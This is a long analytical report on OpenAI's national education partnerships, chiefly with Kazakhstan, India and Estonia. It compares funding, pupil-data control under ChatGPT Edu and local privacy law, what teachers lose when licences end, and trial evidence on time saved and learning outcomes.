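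The results from other members are hard to compare because they measure different things. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers had "engaged" with an AI education assistant called Siraj. In Greece, OpenAI reported that a start-up programme had chosen 21 companies from 240 applicants, which has little to do with schools. A team at Slovakia's education ministry used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers. The ministry was still expanding its cooperation with OpenAI in September, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva rozvíja spoluprácu s OpenAI v oblasti vzdelávania* (2026).

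Greece's rules for schools are more relevant to Kazakhstan than Greece's start-ups are. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November, reports that in May 2026 two Greek ministries set conditions for using AI in secondary education. Schools take part voluntarily, trained teachers supervise, and each school appoints an AI coordinator. The rules ban fully automated grading. Kazakhstan distributed its licences before it had national standards like these.

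Armenia joined in 2026, after the first group of countries. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Armenian education ministry and Firebird, a company that provides AI computing infrastructure in Armenia. The partnership is meant to give 50,000 students, teachers and researchers access to ChatGPT Edu and Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. OpenAI did not give separate figures for schools and universities, so the number of people reached by the September 2026 launch in state schools is unclear.

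The Armenian deal looks a lot like the Kazakh one. In both countries OpenAI's local partner is a company that plans large-scale AI computing and benefits from good relations with the government. Firebird, the Armenian partner, is also using the deal's announcement to promote Firebird Labs, which plans to help build five new companies a year. Freedom Holding pays for the Kazakh licences, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether Firebird pays for the Armenian ones.

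Singapore's education ministry tests AI tools from several suppliers and builds some of its own with the government's technology agency, including tools to help pupils practise their mother tongue. OpenAI supports this work and runs workshops for teachers. So a country can evidently join Education for Countries without buying ChatGPT Edu for all its teachers.

Any talks with Turkmenistan have yet to produce a public agreement. OpenAI planned to announce another group of members later in 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December. Its newest country partnership, a 17 November agreement with Chile, covers public administration, civil servants' skills and start-ups, with no obvious role for schools. A US Commerce Department programme that promotes exports of American AI supports the deal, so OpenAI's international expansion also serves American trade policy, at least in Chile.

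### Who pays in each country?

| Deal | Payer | Users | Term | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Freedom Holding | 165,000, mostly educators | Three years, according to the government | None |
| India, Learning Accelerator | OpenAI | About 500,000 educators and students promised | Six months | Free to users |
| India, universities | Probably the universities | More than 100,000 promised | Not disclosed | None |
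| United States, ChatGPT for Teachers | OpenAI | More than 300,000 educators and staff at partner organisations | Until June 2028 | Free to users |
| Estonia | The state and private donors, half each | About 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers in the first year | Three school years planned | €4 million for the whole first year |
| Armenia | Not disclosed | 50,000 students, teachers and researchers planned | Not disclosed | None |

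Estonia is the only country in the table with a published budget, €4 million. That is about €160 for each pupil and teacher, but it also covers training and other work, so it can't be treated as the price of a licence. Estonians can use the budget to consider whether the whole programme is worth the money, while Kazakhs have no published figure to use.

Estonia also spreads the cost more widely. The developer of Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn, gave €3,700, and the state matches each euro from private donors, according to the district's announcement. More than 30 supporters have contributed over €1 million, according to TI-Hüpe. No single company could end the programme by withdrawing, as Freedom Holding perhaps could in Kazakhstan.

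The Estonian model has its own weakness, though, because the state continues to pay its half only as long as private donors pay theirs. If several donors stopped giving at once, schools could lose twice the amount withdrawn. "Over €1 million" may also be well short of half of the first year's budget, or €2 million, unless the total is out of date.

In the United States, OpenAI can reach teachers without a national agreement. It launched ChatGPT for Teachers with partners that had nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. In August 2026, it added 55 school systems in 20 states that together employ more than 100,000 educators and staff. The new partners include four of the country's 20 largest public school districts.

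OpenAI has also made it easier for American districts to join by signing a standard privacy agreement that districts in 16 states can adopt without negotiating their own. It signed a separate agreement for California. Maryland is not among the 16 states, and Lora (2026), in *Baltimore City Public Schools sign on to ChatGPT for Teachers*, reports that Baltimore was the only Maryland district to join in August. This is only one case, but a district with few lawyers is surely more likely to sign an agreement that its neighbours already use.

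### OpenAI's own account of its aims

OpenAI bases its case mainly on what it calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. It argues that a new technology brings the biggest economic gains when many people use it every day, and that schools are one of the best places to teach them how. It also cites projections that nearly 40% of the core skills workers need will change by 2030. In its Estonian announcement, OpenAI also raised fairness, saying that access to AI is uneven and that national programmes can reach students who would otherwise miss out.

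A second argument is that pupils already use AI, whatever their schools do. *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, argues that teachers become more important as AI improves and that governments should give them the skills and confidence to use it.

OpenAI bases its decision to train teachers first partly on a survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. The survey found that 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. Among students without guidance from a teacher, 36% let AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Guidance may not explain this difference, because good teachers may be more likely both to give it and to set work that students want to do themselves. Still, the difference is large enough that training teachers first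 seems sensible.

In its November report, OpenAI also gives advice that could work against its interests. It recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse, and asks governments to consider the full cost before they buy. According to 박, OpenAI accepts in the report that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

This advice is good, and a company interested only in quick sales would have little reason to give it. But OpenAI relied on these same measures in its own May update, which presented Kazakh prompts and survey answers, and Slovak teachers' reports of higher productivity, as "concrete signals of positive impact". OpenAI has promised to share the Estonian results, and readers can judge its sincerity by whether it publishes them even if they are disappointing.

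The product for Estonian pupils also counts in OpenAI's favour. In a survey, 182 pupils rated their satisfaction with it at an average of 3.07 out of 5, well below the target of 4.2. Some complained that it asked too many questions or that ordinary ChatGPT was better. If OpenAI had only wanted as many young users as possible, it probably wouldn't have helped build something more annoying than its free chatbot. However, the Estonians insisted on this design, so it may reflect their priorities more than OpenAI's.

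### The commercial reasoning

OpenAI's educational and commercial aims largely align, since closing the "capability overhang" also means that more people use its products. The middle column of the table lists OpenAI's stated reasons or plans, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Part of the approach | Stated by OpenAI | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers before pupils | Teachers need tools and training so that they can lead the use of AI in class | One teacher can introduce ChatGPT to a whole class |
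| Free or cheap entry | Everyone should benefit from AI; in India, no plan to make money "as of now" | Teachers get used to ChatGPT before they compare it with rivals |
| Local partners | Partners understand local conditions | Partners can pay, connect the software and deal with ministries |
| Research | Results can inform policy and "future technology design" | OpenAI learns what schools want before its competitors do |
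| Later paid use | No stated plan to charge the teachers who now have free access | Governments may renew at their own expense or buy other products |

The research is the clearest example of how OpenAI benefits, because the company has said so itself. In another post on its work with governments, OpenAI described working "hand-in-hand with governments to improve our models and education tools". It also uses feedback from American school districts to learn what teachers and administrators need next. Schools could benefit too, since they would get a product that fits their work better, and a company that ignored their complaints would be a worse supplier.

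Technology analyst Daniel Rasmus (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s ‘Education for Countries’ Proposes to Build the New AI Learning Stack* that the programme is an attempt to supply the layers of technology on which national education systems would run, a stronger claim than OpenAI itself makes. The May version of the offer fits this reading, because OpenAI promised members access to Codex and its API along with ChatGPT. A ministry that builds its own tutoring software on the API would depend on OpenAI more than one whose teachers only use a chatbot. This dependence could suit both sides for years, and would become a problem mainly if prices rose or the ministry wanted to leave.

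Teachers alone are unlikely to bring in much money. If one in ten of the 300,000 American educators and staff later paid the same rate as the University of Georgia, OpenAI would earn about $8 million a year, which would hardly justify the free licences and training.

Pupils are a much bigger market than teachers. At an assumed $2 a month, licences for all of Kazakhstan's schoolchildren would cost about $94 million a year, compared with about $4 million for the current 165,000 licences. Estonia expanded from teachers to pupils in about five months. There is no evidence that Kazakhstan plans a similar national expansion, and OpenAI's policy is to start with small pilots in high schools. But expanding to pupils would be easier in a country that already has trained teachers and working accounts.

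Governments may never pay for pupils. Many pupils already use the free version, and the Estonian survey suggests that some prefer it. OpenAI could still benefit if pupils or their employers later bought subscriptions. It has not published how much it expects to earn this way, so the size of its commercial motive is uncertain.

According to OpenAI, hundreds of universities work with it to give students access to ChatGPT Edu, and most of those students are adults. OpenAI's free offers to schools may partly aim to repeat its successful university business with younger users, at a slower pace.

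OpenAI also has to move quickly because its rivals want the same customers. Google supplies Gemini to Estonian teachers, and both Google and Microsoft have education projects in India. Elon Musk's company xAI announced in December 2025 that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in El Salvador's public schools over two years, whereas OpenAI usually starts with teachers. A government can use this competition to get better terms if it hasn't committed to one company. Estonia has kept that option, and Riin Saadjärv, head of education technology at its education ministry, told The Innovator that the ministry would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria.

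## Who controls the data, and what happens when the licences end?

Under OpenAI's standard terms, the organisation that signs the contract controls the data in ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days after the contract ends. The Kazakh contract is between three companies. They have not said which of them controls the data or who will pay after the third year. Most Indian teachers who took up OpenAI's free offers have ChatGPT Go, a personal plan that lets OpenAI train its models on users' conversations.

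### A pupil's essay in ChatGPT Edu

Suppose a teacher in Karaganda uses ChatGPT to help her write feedback on an essay by Dana, who is 14. She pastes in the essay, which is about Dana's father's illness, and adds Dana's marks for the term. OpenAI's servers now hold a child's name and grades and information about her father's health.

OpenAI stores the conversation, including Dana's essay, until the teacher deletes it, unless her organisation has set a time limit. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) gives storage until deletion as the default and 90 days as the shortest limit a company can set. OpenAI (2026) also promises ChatGPT Edu customers control over storage times.

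OpenAI does not train its models on the essay by default. But according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, the administrators of a teacher's account may be able to opt in to sharing its data to improve the models.

Administrators may also be able to read, export and delete users' conversations. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded this as a change to OpenAI's privacy terms on 28 May 2026. Under the earlier wording, only users could view their own conversations. The new wording may partly describe powers that some organisations already had through OpenAI's compliance tool. The same update gave OpenAI more discretion to keep deleted data, for example when it considers this reasonably necessary to protect others from harm.

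Many institutions don't read their staff's conversations. The University of Tartu assures employees that its IT department cannot see them. The University of Colorado gives the same assurance on its *ChatGPT Edu* page, although it collects each user's name, email address, department and usage data.

Nobody has announced who the administrators are in Kazakhstan. They could work for individual schools, for regional education departments or for Bilim Group, the Freedom Holding subsidiary whose website teachers use to activate their licences. If they work for Bilim Group, its employees might be able to read what teachers write about their pupils. There is no sign that this has happened, and the parties could easily rule it out publicly.

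It is also unclear where the data is stored. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where new Edu customers can choose to store their content, including India but not Kazakhstan. OpenAI can also keep the computing that generates replies within a region, but only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. An Indian university could therefore store its conversations in India while servers abroad generate the replies.

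### The same essay in a free account

If a teacher uses her own free account, no administrator can read the conversation, but OpenAI may train its models on it unless she has opted out. The same default applies to consumer plans generally, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*, a summary of OpenAI's help pages.

| | ChatGPT Edu | Free account or ChatGPT Go |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI train models on the essay? | No, unless the organisation opts in | Yes, unless the teacher opts out |
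| Can the employer read the conversation? | Possibly | No |
| Who decides how long OpenAI stores it? | The organisation, or the teacher if it sets no limit | The teacher |
| Choice of storage region | Yes, for eligible new customers | No |

A model is very unlikely to repeat Dana's essay word for word. But once OpenAI had trained a model on the essay, neither the school nor her parents could remove it from that model.

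The teacher can avoid most of the problem, whichever account she uses, by leaving out Dana's name and marks. Tartu tells its staff not to enter health or social data, even though they have ChatGPT Edu. Leaving out health data would be difficult here because the essay is about the father's illness, which might identify the family in a small town even without a name.

OpenAI makes the customer responsible for any consent the law requires. It has also loosened its terms for younger children. Its *Business terms* (2023) banned customers from sending it personal information about children under 13. The May 2025 version of its services agreement had no such ban, and required parents' consent only before minors used the service themselves. A primary school teacher who uploads an eight-year-old's story would have broken the old terms but not necessarily the newer ones.

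OpenAI makes stronger promises to American schools. In its Student Data Privacy Agreement, OpenAI (2025) accepts that pupils' data belongs to the school and promises not to sell it or use it for targeted advertising, but the agreement defines "Privacy Laws" as American laws only. Schools in Kazakhstan and India have the same protection only if their own contracts provide it.

### What Kazakh law requires

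Kazakhstan's 2013 personal data law generally requires organisations to get consent before they collect or use someone's data, and parents consent for their children. A general consent form from the start of the school year may not cover data use by a chatbot run by an American company.

The law also requires organisations to store personal data in a database inside Kazakhstan, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's list of regions. It allows transfers abroad under certain conditions, for example with consent. A school could perhaps argue that Dana's official record stays in the class register and OpenAI receives only a copy of one essay. A teacher would need a lawyer or the regulator to determine whether that argument works.

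Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence, in force since January 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and requires companies to tell users when a product uses AI. It does not appear to contain a specific rule on uploading pupils' work.

The president's May decree calls for stronger protection of pupils' personal data, The Times of Central Asia reported, but the details depend on national standards that the government may not have approved yet. UNESCO also recommends protecting students' data and setting a minimum age of 13 for children who use generative AI independently. Even if Kazakhstan adopted that age limit, it would not settle Dana's case, because she is old enough and never used ChatGPT.

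In *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan*, Turlov said that the project's data protection "fully" complies with the law and international practice. He may be right, because the main agreement could include a special arrangement for data storage. But no regulator, ministry or outside expert seems to have published an assessment.

OpenAI has passed an independent audit of its security controls. The audit is useful evidence that OpenAI protects data from intruders, but it doesn't show whether the project meets the Kazakh storage rule. OpenAI's standard Data Processing Addendum (OpenAI, 2025) also lets customers do their own inspection once a year, at their own expense, if the law requires it. The results are confidential, so even if Freedom Holding or Bilim Group has done an inspection, parents might never see them.

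### The dispute over Kazakhtelecom's school platform

An argument about school data, unrelated to ChatGPT, began in the Kazakh press in November 2026. It concerns OQU, the platform that Kazakhtelecom built on the national education database.

Киселёв reports that Kazakhtelecom wrote to all 20 regional governments, inviting them to connect their schools for a monthly fee per school plus a one-off connection charge. He calculates that if every school and college signed up, the monthly fees would total 39.6 billion tenge (nearly $90 million) a year before tax. That is about twice the highest estimate for the yearly cost of the ChatGPT Edu licences.

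The database is also far more sensitive than a teacher's chat history. It has about 70 connections to other state systems, and a child's record can include vaccinations, disability, guardianship, and registration with psychiatric or addiction services. Kazakhtelecom's offer to schools includes a system for detecting bullying, violence and suicidal intentions. Киселёв asks who would see such an entry a year later, and what would happen to a child flagged by mistake.

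His main objection is that the state is buying back access to its own data. Kazakhtelecom told him that OQU is part of the national database, which belongs to the state. The Ministry of Education replied that a state company, Taldau, already maintains the database with public money, while Kazakhtelecom is responsible for modernising it. Schools might therefore pay twice for some of the work. But the fee also covers data storage and user support, and without the contract it's impossible to tell how much the two services overlap.

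Kazakhtelecom said it invests its own money and processes the data with parents' consent. It treats its earnings as a trade secret, and a confidentiality clause covers the terms of the contract. According to Киселёв, the plan was to have OQU fully running in December 2025 but not to test its information security until May 2029. An existing 2022 certificate covers the older database.

Kazakh schools can stop using ChatGPT if the terms become unattractive, but they can't opt out of the national education database. This puts Kazakhtelecom in a much stronger position than OpenAI. But the contracts for both projects are confidential, so schools and parents have to trust assurances they can't check.

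### What Indian law requires

India's main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to prepare for most of the duties, which are due to apply from May 2027. Until then, schools work under older and narrower rules.

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. An organisation generally needs verifiable consent from a parent before it processes a child's data, and it may not track children or show them targeted advertising. The rules exempt schools from some of these requirements, but only for tracking and monitoring that serve education or children's safety. Using a chatbot to comment on an essay may not fit that exemption, so a cautious school would ask parents for consent.

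The type of account will matter more once these duties apply. The Act requires an organisation to have a valid contract with any company that processes data on its behalf. A university with ChatGPT Edu has one, but if a school teacher uploads essays to her personal ChatGPT Go account, her school probably has no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's free year of Go may have promoted this habit, which Indian schools will soon have to discourage.

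Indian law is less strict than Kazakh law about where data is stored. It generally allows transfers abroad, although the government can restrict them to particular countries. Indian universities can choose local storage for new Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025).

### What a teacher would lose

After a year or two with ChatGPT Edu, a teacher may have hundreds of conversations, a collection of worksheets and a few custom GPTs with her own rules. If her school or sponsor removes her licence, she loses access to the workspace immediately, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. If the whole contract ends, OpenAI deletes the content within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has arranged otherwise.

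If Kazakhstan's contract ended on 1 June, just after the school year, OpenAI could delete everything before teachers came back from their summer holidays.

OpenAI does have an export tool for Edu. A teacher requests a copy of her data, waits up to seven days and downloads a ZIP file with her conversations and the files she used in them. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* describes several limits:

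- The tool is off until the workspace's owner enables it.
- It is unavailable in any workspace with regional storage.
- A teacher can upload the exported file to a personal account as reference material, but this does not restore her old chats there.

Because of the second limit, Indian universities must choose between storing their data in India to satisfy local rules and letting their lecturers use the export tool. Educators in Kazakhstan can use the tool only if nobody has chosen a foreign storage region for their workspace.

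The simplest protection is to save finished worksheets outside ChatGPT. The University of Tartu advises its staff to keep copies of important material in university storage. A teacher who does this will lose her drafts but little that she needs for next year's lessons. She can also copy the instructions in a custom GPT, since they are ordinary text.

Teachers can transfer their habits to another chatbot fairly easily. A teacher who has learned to ask ChatGPT for an easier version of a test, and to check the answer key, can do the same in Google's Gemini. For Kazakhstan as a whole, the connection to BilimClass is a bigger obstacle to switching, since a new supplier would need a similar one. But Bilim Group controls BilimClass and could presumably connect another chatbot to it.

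### Who pays next?

The Kazakh parties have published no renewal or exit terms, but OpenAI's standard agreement gives some idea of what they might be. In the May 2025 version, each customer's order form determined whether the agreement renewed automatically, and a customer that wanted to leave or buy less had to give at least 30 days' notice. If a customer reduced its number of licences, OpenAI could reduce or remove its discount.

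That last term might put pressure on Kazakhstan to renew licences that nobody uses, but dropping them would probably still save money. OpenAI counted 44,000 active educators in the first month. If Freedom Holding pays $5 a month for each of the 165,000 licences, the total is $9.9 million a year. If the state took over only 44,000 licences and the price doubled to $10, the bill would be about $5.3 million a year. The ministries would need current usage figures to make that decision, which is another good reason to publish them.

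Freedom Holding might keep paying, especially if it is still discussing its data centre with the government. Universities could pay for their own ChatGPT Edu licences, as many do elsewhere. Schools would find this harder. If neither the company nor the state paid, some teachers would buy a personal plan, but most would probably return to free accounts.

Many Indian teachers have already reached the end of their free access. The six-month AICTE licences were due to run out first, and the free one-year ChatGPT Go subscriptions began to end in November 2026. Teachers who don't want to pay can return to the free plan. Because Go is a personal plan, they should still have their accounts and old conversations, so leaving it is much less disruptive than losing an Edu workspace.

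American teachers have no guarantee of permanent free access either. Their plan is free only for a set period, and OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) allow the company to charge for services it used to provide for free.

The University of Tartu's contract is a useful model because staff knew from the start when it would end. It ran from 5 December 2025 to 5 December 2026. The university promised to review renewal and alternatives before it expired, and warned employees that their data might not stay available. The university also continued to give all staff and students Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free, so a lecturer who lost ChatGPT Edu could switch to it the next day, under data terms the university had already approved.

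Kazakhstan could copy most of this at little cost. The ministries could announce the end date, ask Bilim Group to enable exports and approve at least one alternative. Competition between suppliers and the price cut at the University of California, Davis should help them negotiate.

A teacher who loses her licence could still plan lessons much as before, since free accounts no longer limit text chats. But she would need to turn off model training in her settings and be more careful about what she uploads, because her school would no longer have a contract protecting Dana's essay.

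## Does giving teachers ChatGPT save time or improve teaching?

ChatGPT probably saves teachers some planning time, about 25 minutes a week in the best trial so far, but it is much less clear whether their pupils learn more. In the trial most like the deals in Kazakhstan and India, pupils' average marks did not change and their motivation fell slightly. Most of the encouraging results come from programmes in which pupils use AI themselves, but most of the Kazakh licences are for staff.

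### Planning time

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial in summer 2024 with 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for research on schools, co-funded the trial. In 34 randomly chosen schools, 129 teachers used ChatGPT and an online guide to plan lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, according to the foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide*. The researchers asked teachers in the other schools not to use generative AI for those lessons.

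In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the other group's 81.5. Experts compared samples of both groups' materials without knowing which group had made them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* rates the time result as highly secure, but gives no figure for pupils' progress.

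Most teachers tried ChatGPT for only some of their classes, so using it for every class might save more time. But they used it less as the weeks went on. They usually asked for help with one or two activities, such as quiz questions, and often spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks.

Saving 25 minutes a week adds up to about 15 hours over a 36-week school year. At an assumed price of $5 a month, a licence would cost about $4 for each hour saved. But OpenAI counted only 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan's first month. At that level of use, if Freedom Holding pays for all 165,000 licences, the cost is about $15 per hour saved. A teacher who spent ten hours on training would need about 24 weeks to save that much time.

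The English trial also compared ChatGPT with no AI, but most Kazakh teachers aren't choosing between those two. Nearly half the teachers in the Kazakh survey already planned lessons with AI, and anyone can use ChatGPT for free. A paid licence probably saves teachers who already use AI much less than 25 minutes.

In India, teachers in low-resource schools reported larger time savings from a lesson-planning tool built for them. According to *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), they saved an average of 2.02 hours a week, and the more active users saved 2.64. Many had been writing plans by hand in a required format, and the AI's plans needed few edits to meet that requirement. An education department could save some of that time without AI by requiring less paperwork.

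The Indian figure is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing the same teachers before and after they got the tool, with no control group. The teachers might have spent less time planning later in the year anyway. Savings also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. If the savings followed a bell curve, about three in ten teachers saved no time or spent longer planning.

Newer trials have tested AI on feedback and homework. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of 52 studies that can separate the effect of AI from other causes. Only 12 cover tools for educators. In one, 11 teaching assistants at an American university graded essays, and some of the assistants were given AI-suggested comments. Those assistants gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students improved their essays more, but did not do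 significantly better on a later test.

In another trial, 874 American teachers received standard homework reports, and some could also get AI summaries of them. Pupils whose teachers could get the summaries started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not clearly improve. So AI can also help teachers get more done without shortening their day. That may be good for pupils, but Turlov promised teachers relief from routine tasks.

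### When teachers get the chatbot

The closest test of what Kazakhstan and India are doing took place at a chain of middle and high schools in Turkey. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers there a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the others taught as usual. The analysis covered 14 schools, 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. The chatbot's developers had adapted it to the national curriculum, and over ten weeks teachers used it mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

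Pupils whose teachers had the chatbot found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 46th from the bottom. Average exam scores did not change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker classes before the trial.

The pupils didn't know that their teachers were using AI, so their loss of motivation wasn't just a reaction to the idea of it. Walker and colleagues explain that teachers mostly accepted the chatbot's materials with little revision. The teachers may have handed over the part of planning in which they think about what their own pupils will find interesting or difficult. The trial does not prove this explanation, though the loss of motivation was larger among pupils whose teachers had already used AI heavily.

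This is one trial in one school chain, with a model that OpenAI has since improved on, so I would not conclude from it that ChatGPT makes teachers worse. But of the review's 12 studies of tools for educators, it is the only one that gave ordinary classroom teachers a general chatbot and then tested their pupils. A better model may also not help if the problem is that teachers stop adapting the material.

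By contrast, a narrower tool helped weaker instructors. In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, some tutors received specific, live suggestions on what to say next in online mathematics sessions. Their pupils were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. With a general chatbot, teachers have to work out for themselves what to ask and whether the reply is any good.

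### When pupils use AI

Most trials in lower- and middle-income countries have tested tutoring or feedback for pupils, which is a different intervention from giving teachers a chatbot.

| Country | What happened | Participants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Teachers used a chatbot to prepare materials | 193 teachers, 2,816 pupils | Ten weeks | No change in average exam scores; motivation down 0.11 SD |
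| Sierra Leone | Pupils used an AI tutor in pairs during lessons | 1,423 pupils | Eight weeks | Mathematics up 0.258 SD |
| Nigeria | Pupils used a chatbot in after-school sessions | Secondary pupils in Edo State | Six weeks | Test scores up about 0.3 SD |
| Ghana | Pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot on their phones | About 1,000 pupils | Eight months | Mathematics up about 0.37 SD |
| Turkey | Pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 | About 1,000 pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Unaided exam scores 17% lower with the ordinary chatbot |
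| Brazil | Pupils received AI feedback on essays | About 19,000 pupils | One school year | Better essay scores |

Ranjan (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Killed Homework. Can AI Tutors Save Learning in India?* that six weeks with an AI tutor "matched up to two years of school" in the World Bank's trial in Nigeria. This comparison partly reflects how little pupils usually learn in a year. If a normal year adds 0.15 standard deviations, a gain of 0.3 equals two years. The pupils also worked with teachers' guidance and, like those in Ghana, got extra lessons that the comparison group didn't, so some of the gain in both countries may come from the additional time.

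Sierra Leone is the better model for ordinary lessons. Teachers there used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics classes, set the goals themselves and led class discussions. The gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 60th from the bottom. But Google helped test its own product. Pupils who were already good at mathematics also gained more, so the tool could widen gaps within a class.

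The Turkish trial with pupils shows that high scores on practice exercises can be misleading. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on these exercises, and those with a tutoring version did 127% better, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. Once the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had it. The tutoring version, which gave hints rather than answers, largely avoided this harm.

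Among 6,997 American pupils aged about 11 to 14, an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations slowed practice without improving overall learning.

I found no comparable Indian trial of teacher access that measured what pupils learned. *Shiksha Copilot* measured teachers' planning time and stress, and the IIT Madras study has not reported results. The successful tutoring trials don't show that the Learning Accelerator's licences for school teachers would work, though they may be a good argument for a carefully designed pupil programme in India.

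The evidence for universities is more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and gave them technical support. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term.

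Students in the classes with AI did 0.26 to 0.32 SD better on exams they took without it, while the typical gain in randomised trials in schools is about 0.10 SD. The estimate is imprecise, because the plausible range at the level of whole classes is 0.02 to 0.51 SD. The classes were also mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar applied fields.

A lecturer with ChatGPT Edu could build similar tools. One co-author works at IIM Ahmedabad, which has licences for its whole campus. Kazakhstan's university licences are officially for staff, so lecturers there would also need a way to let students use the tools.

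### Estonia has no learning results yet

OpenAI has tested study mode on more than 300 college students. Those who used it for microeconomics scored roughly 15% higher than students with ordinary online resources, but results differed by subject, according to Tech Defused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* that the important question is whether the gains last. It has developed measures for this with Stanford and the University of Tartu, its partners in the Estonian trial.

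The Estonian findings were due later in 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, but the researchers do not appear to have published any by early December. Meanwhile, Estonia is expanding AI Leap to vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

The results so far are about adoption. In *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, programme manager Piret Oppi reports on a spring survey of nearly 800 teachers. About 95% had used AI at work, mostly ChatGPT, and a third had also used Gemini. In a survey from late 2024, 47% of teachers had never used AI. Oppi warns that frequent use does not mean a teacher is ready to teach with AI.

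Schools also differ widely. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in the pupils' programme describes interviewing 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April. At some of the schools, people did not know how to create an account. The sample is small, but it suggests that the programme has barely started at some schools, which national averages don't show.

The Estonian trial tests the version of ChatGPT adapted for pupils, not teachers' use of ordinary ChatGPT, so even a positive result would be little evidence about Kazakhstan's deal.

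### Why surveys and usage counts aren't enough

In OpenAI's survey, nine in ten Kazakh educators called ChatGPT Edu useful, but the survey measured opinion rather than time saved or teaching quality. Surveys of workshop participants also overrepresent keen teachers, who are more likely to attend. If a ministry invites 1,000 teachers to a workshop, 200 come, and 160 of them find it helpful, the organisers can report 80% satisfaction after hearing from only a fifth of the teachers they invited.

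Satisfaction would be a poor guide to learning even if everyone answered. In an English study described by Walker and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more, but learned the least when they used it alone. In the university trial by Li and colleagues, learning improved but course ratings did not.

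Usage counts also don't show whether ChatGPT saves teachers time. Kazakh educators sent an average of 34 prompts each in the first month, but a teacher might send that many because ChatGPT is saving her hours or because she has to keep correcting it.

A comparison group is still missing. If test scores rise by five points in schools with ChatGPT Edu, the licences may have helped, but they probably had no effect if scores rise just as much in similar schools without it. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces independent studies that make this kind of comparison for about 21,000 pupils in 14 American states. Accelerate, which funds research on learning, plans to publish every result.

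### The critics' case

One worry is that teachers will lose skills or never develop them. Kirschner's title, *Efficient ≠ Good*, sums up the objection that a teacher can prepare faster but teach worse. New teachers may be most at risk. *Beyond Tools* (2025) describes how the company MagicSchool promotes its lesson-plan generator to both new and experienced teachers. The tool gives beginners a structured starting point while they are still learning to plan for themselves.

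Teachers have reasonable answers to this. In interviews for *Relief or displacement?* (2025), several said AI gave them creative ideas, and one valued its support when she was exhausted. According to Stanford SCALE's *Lessons That Are Shaping Our 2026 Learning Agenda*, the evidence most consistently supports using AI for planning and administration. The English experts also found no loss of quality, but a ten-week trial is too short to detect a slow loss of skill. Schools could reduce this risk by having new teachers draft their own plans before asking ChatGPT to criticise them.

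A second concern is errors in smaller languages. None of the trials above tested ChatGPT in Kazakh, where having to correct mistakes and unnatural phrasing could reduce the time teachers save. Language is a concern even in Estonia's well-funded programme. An independent analysis commissioned by the programme lists the sustainability of the Estonian language and culture among 12 risks, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

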